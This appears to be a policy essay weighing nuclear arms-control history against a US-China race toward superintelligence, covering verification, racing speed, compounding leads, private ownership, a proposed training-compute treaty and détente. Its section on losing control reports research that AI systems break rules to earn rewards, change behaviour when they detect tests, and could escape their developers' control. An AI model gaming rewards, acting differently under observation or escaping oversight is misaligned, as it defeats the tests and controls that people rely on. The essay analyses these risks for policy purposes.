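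AI may also move other weapons into the dead zone. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so it could pass for a cargo ship. New software might turn a fleet of farm drones into a reconnaissance force within hours.

Governments can sometimes make military and civilian uses of a technology distinguishable even when the technology itself is the same. In the early 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while civilian agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Nobody did this to help arms control, but it made missiles and space rockets easy to tell apart.

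Vaynman and Volpe want an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members would give military AI its own hardware, isolated networks or a digital watermark, and would refuse military AI and security guarantees to countries that didn't follow the rules. Their model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate rules for nuclear exports.

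A watermark can show that a marked system is military, but an unmarked system could still be military. Vaynman and Volpe also say in a footnote that the cartel can hold only if cheating brings a small, short-lived advantage and the first state to reach human-level AI doesn't gain the means to eliminate its adversaries. A second-place state would therefore need the cartel most if a decisive advantage were possible, which is also when the cartel would be least likely to hold.

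Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to the dead-zone argument. They agree that controlling AI in general is unlikely to work, but think a project to build superintelligence would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. No economy depends on superintelligence yet, so inspectors could watch the project without learning much else, provided the government kept its military computing in other buildings.

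Their December 2024 reply has one weak point. Companies develop their most advanced AI by training larger versions of the models they sell, so a step towards superintelligence may look like work on next year's product. Limiting the size of training runs avoids this problem, because inspectors don't need to know what a run is for, but it also stops a lot of ordinary commercial work.

### No explosion to mark the threshold

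The atomic bomb arrived publicly on a known date, with terrible effect. According to research that Hatz reviews, the shock led governments between 1944 and 1951 to seriously consider proposals, including the Baruch Plan, that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. Without a comparable event, governments may remain uncertain about AI for many years.

Kreps therefore thinks a faster, more open race might be safer. She assumes that human-level AI is 15 to 30 years away, and that governments can meanwhile follow one another's progress through test results and the scale of training. The finished systems might also help prevent wars, because rivals could use them to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would escalate. She accepts that a state could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stayed secretive.

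Her historical evidence comes from the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. But most of these came after both superpowers had tested bombs, so a clear threshold did not prevent them. Washington and Moscow were uncertain about each other's intentions, and a faster AI race would not remove that kind of uncertainty.

Brundage thinks speed itself leads to disaster because companies and governments neglect safety when they hurry. In 2025, AI companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage accepts that companies had become better at testing, but says that in that case they should have fixed more known problems before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors did.

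He also warns of a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other too quickly for people to step in. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. A hotline between presidents would be too slow to stop such a war.

After the advances of 2026, Brundage's forecast for 2027 looks much closer to the true pace of progress than Kreps's 15 to 30 years. The race has become faster, as Kreps wanted, but leading companies keep their strongest systems to themselves, so it lacks the openness that was supposed to make it safer.

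The two proposals overlap. Brundage wants shared safety standards, independent audits and rewards for governments that comply, and the audits would supply much of the information that Kreps wants governments to have. But audits take time to set up, and *Against racing to AGI* points out that a race leaves less time for reaching agreements.

### A lead that keeps paying

In the late 1960s, McNamara's analysts estimated that if 400 one-megaton American warheads reached their targets in the Soviet Union, they would kill 30 percent of the population and destroy 76 percent of industry. With 800 warheads, those figures would rise to 39 and 77 percent. A country that can already destroy its rival gains little from more warheads, which is one reason China could rely for decades on a far smaller arsenal than America's.

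*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that more AI might continue to bring large gains, both in AI and in other technologies. Whether a lead grows depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder.

Suppose a doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months and doubles the speed of research. If each doubling needs 50 percent more work than the one before, the second takes nine months and the third takes less than seven. Now suppose a rival follows the same path six months behind. After 18 months, both countries have completed one doubling. After 42 months, the leader has completed seven and the rival only four, so the leader's AI is about eight times as capable by this measure. But if each doubling needs three times as much work as the one before, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and a six-month lead matters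 less and less.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of such acceleration may already be visible, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering behind new AI. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change an economy or an army. Katzke and Futerman add that a slowly growing lead is unlikely to become decisive, because other countries would see it coming and could copy the leader or interfere.

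Fearon's argument also suggests that if the second-place state's nuclear arsenal remains secure, the difference in returns would affect who becomes rich and influential more than who survives. Diminishing returns restrained the Cold War arms race less than one might expect, since the superpowers kept adding warheads long after they could destroy each other.

If advances in AI keep bringing gains, a leader that has promised to stop at a certain level will give up more each year by keeping its promise. A promise to share a fixed percentage of its gains would be easier to keep, because the leader would always retain the larger part.

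### Companies hold the technology

From 1946 until it allowed private ownership in 1964, the American government owned all the material in the country that could fuel a bomb. The uranium Eisenhower offered to other countries therefore belonged to his government. But the most advanced American AI belongs to private companies, and Mueller points out that the government has only limited influence over them.

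Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, describes how little regulation AI companies face. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking some of them to submit powerful new models for government review 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary. Ferguson compares the leading companies to the five mafia families in *The Godfather*, fighting over a new market that no regulator can control. The companies also have their own views on foreign policy. In May, Anthropic urged American policymakers to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

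A president might promise Beijing access to a model, but its developer could refuse to provide it. The government can block chip exports by denying a licence, but to hand over a company's model it would have to buy access or force the company to cooperate. A second-place state should therefore put more trust in offers of things the American government controls, such as export licences, tax revenue and limits on American weapons.

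Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to cooperate more than this suggests, because joining an international agreement can be good for business. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because it could have lost $600 million a year if it were shut out of regulated markets. Governments are also large customers for AI and can require suppliers to follow the rules. These incentives would probably be enough to make companies label military systems or screen foreign buyers, but they would be much weaker if an agreement required a company to stop developing its main product.

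Private ownership may also make the race easier to monitor. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to publicise their breakthroughs because customers and investors reward them for it. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release but announced it, along with details of the software flaws it had found. A secret government project would have given China less warning.

### Losing control of what the leader builds

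A country in an arms race has always risked falling behind or provoking a war. Rendall and colleagues argue that the AI race adds the danger of losing control of AI altogether. Developers reward a system for its behavior in training without knowing what causes that behavior, so a system with the wrong goals can pass its tests. Such a system might harm people without hating them, simply because it needs the same resources.

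Some warning signs are already visible. Rendall and colleagues cite official reports on a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards. Leading models can also often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour. This evidence makes successful tests less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a superintelligent system would escape control.

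Rendall and colleagues also criticise Fearon for seeming to dismiss superintelligence because nobody can define it. They argue that a threat can be hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine, without being unlikely. This is a fair warning against treating Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons as general reassurance about AI. He says he has no considered view on the danger of AI acting on its own.

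Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that make the race seem worth winning also suggest that winning could be a disaster. People who want to race assume that superintelligence could overpower any rival's armed forces. If so, the winner's own forces could not stop a system that had escaped the winner's control. A decisive lead would also require extremely rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the system stayed obedient, whoever commanded it could use it to take over the country.

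Somebody who expects gradual progress and a modest military advantage can reject this argument. But that person also has much less reason to race.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows that a rational government might race despite the danger. In the example, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10 percent would reverse the decision.

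They use a simple game to show how little trust such an agreement might need. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. (Read in the usual way, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back. This must be a mistake, because holding back would then always be best.) With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could be far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If it were worth more than 10, a state would do better to race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

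The danger of losing control also weakens any offer to share benefits, because a leader that has lost control has nothing to share. In the earlier numerical example, with q at 0.9, the second-place state would refrain from attacking only if it saw at least a 56 percent chance that the leader would keep its word. Suppose a leader with a decisive advantage also has a 30 percent chance of losing control, which would leave the second-place state with nothing. If an attack is still worth 70, the required chance rises to 79 percent. Once the chance of losing control passes 44 percent, the second-place state would attack even if it were certain the leader meant to keep its promise.

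The leader would do more to ease this fear by showing that it could control its AI, or by slowing down until it could, than by offering larger gifts. Unlike a promise to share, this caution is in the leader's own interest, because its people would be among the first victims if it lost control. But a leader will be cautious only if it takes the danger seriously, and Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction.

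### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Some people conclude that no country should build superintelligence for now. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to prevent it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction.

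The United States and China would lead a coalition that eventually included almost every country. People could go on using existing AI, but the treaty would limit new training according to the number of calculations involved:

| Size of training run, in calculations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

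DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so the treaty would have banned it. The treaty would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to keep the excess at a monitored site.

The treaty would also ban research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues dislike this ban but think it is necessary, because better methods have cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, few enough to need no approval. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so tracking them may be possible, though it would seriously intrude on scientific life.

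Unlike an offer of shared benefits, the treaty doesn't depend on the winner's generosity, which is a great advantage for the second-place state. If the ban reduced q to zero, the state in the example would wait even if it had no trust in the leader and slower growth cut N from 100 to 70. The leader would give up more. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that everyone would go without some useful technology, perhaps for decades.

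They also admit that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggest starting with openness and confidence-building. Enforcement would be another problem. The coalition would begin with sanctions but could then disrupt a forbidden project, which would be extremely dangerous if the project belonged to China or the United States. Katzke and Futerman think force would rarely be needed, because no state would want to build superintelligence if it believed that others were holding back. That might be true of governments that share their view of the danger, but not of one that thinks it can control superintelligence.

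### The case for détente

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, calls nuclear weapons policy a "satisfactory template" for controlling AI. This is too optimistic because AI is much harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Hatz makes a more careful case for the comparison, one that doesn't require AI to be much like a bomb. Nuclear history provides a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence, examples of what to avoid, and proof that governments have seriously discussed radical proposals.

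Ferguson bases the most specific plan on the comparison. He likens 2026 to 1945–1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and proposes an AI version of détente, the easing of tension that accompanied the arms agreements of the 1970s. The United States and China would agree to limits on AI and prevent the spread of models as capable as Mythos Preview.

Without such an agreement, Ferguson fears that China might act before the United States can use its lead to launch a cyberattack. It could try to take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. It might manage this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving Washington to decide whether to fight over it. This would be a less obvious act of war than bombing American data centres, and it would give China something it badly needs. But Ferguson's belief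 that the crisis is closer than most experts think rests largely on his reading of Xi Jinping's psychology.

Ferguson says that the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that being behind and vulnerable might instead lead China to refuse. A study that Hatz cites concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Unlike the Soviet Union in 1946, however, China can already retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it could accept inspections with less fear that they would leave it defenceless.

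The level of AI that Ferguson wanted to contain has already spread. Anthropic expected others to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months, and by November a Chinese model had roughly matched it at building cyber exploits. In one way this helps his plan, since the two countries would be keeping a dangerous ability from everyone else, much as the superpowers did with the bomb. Governments can also count chips much as they count uranium. But a finished model, unlike a warhead, can be copied, so once a developer lets anyone download it, no agreement can get it back.

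Nuclear lessons about how states behave are the most likely to hold for AI. A country that can retaliate is dangerous to attack, however advanced its enemy's technology. A promise is unreliable if the state that made it will soon have the power and the motive to break it. A rival is unlikely to accept an agreement that permanently leaves it behind. An AI agreement that restricted only China would resemble the Baruch Plan much more than the arms agreements of the 1970s, which limited both superpowers.
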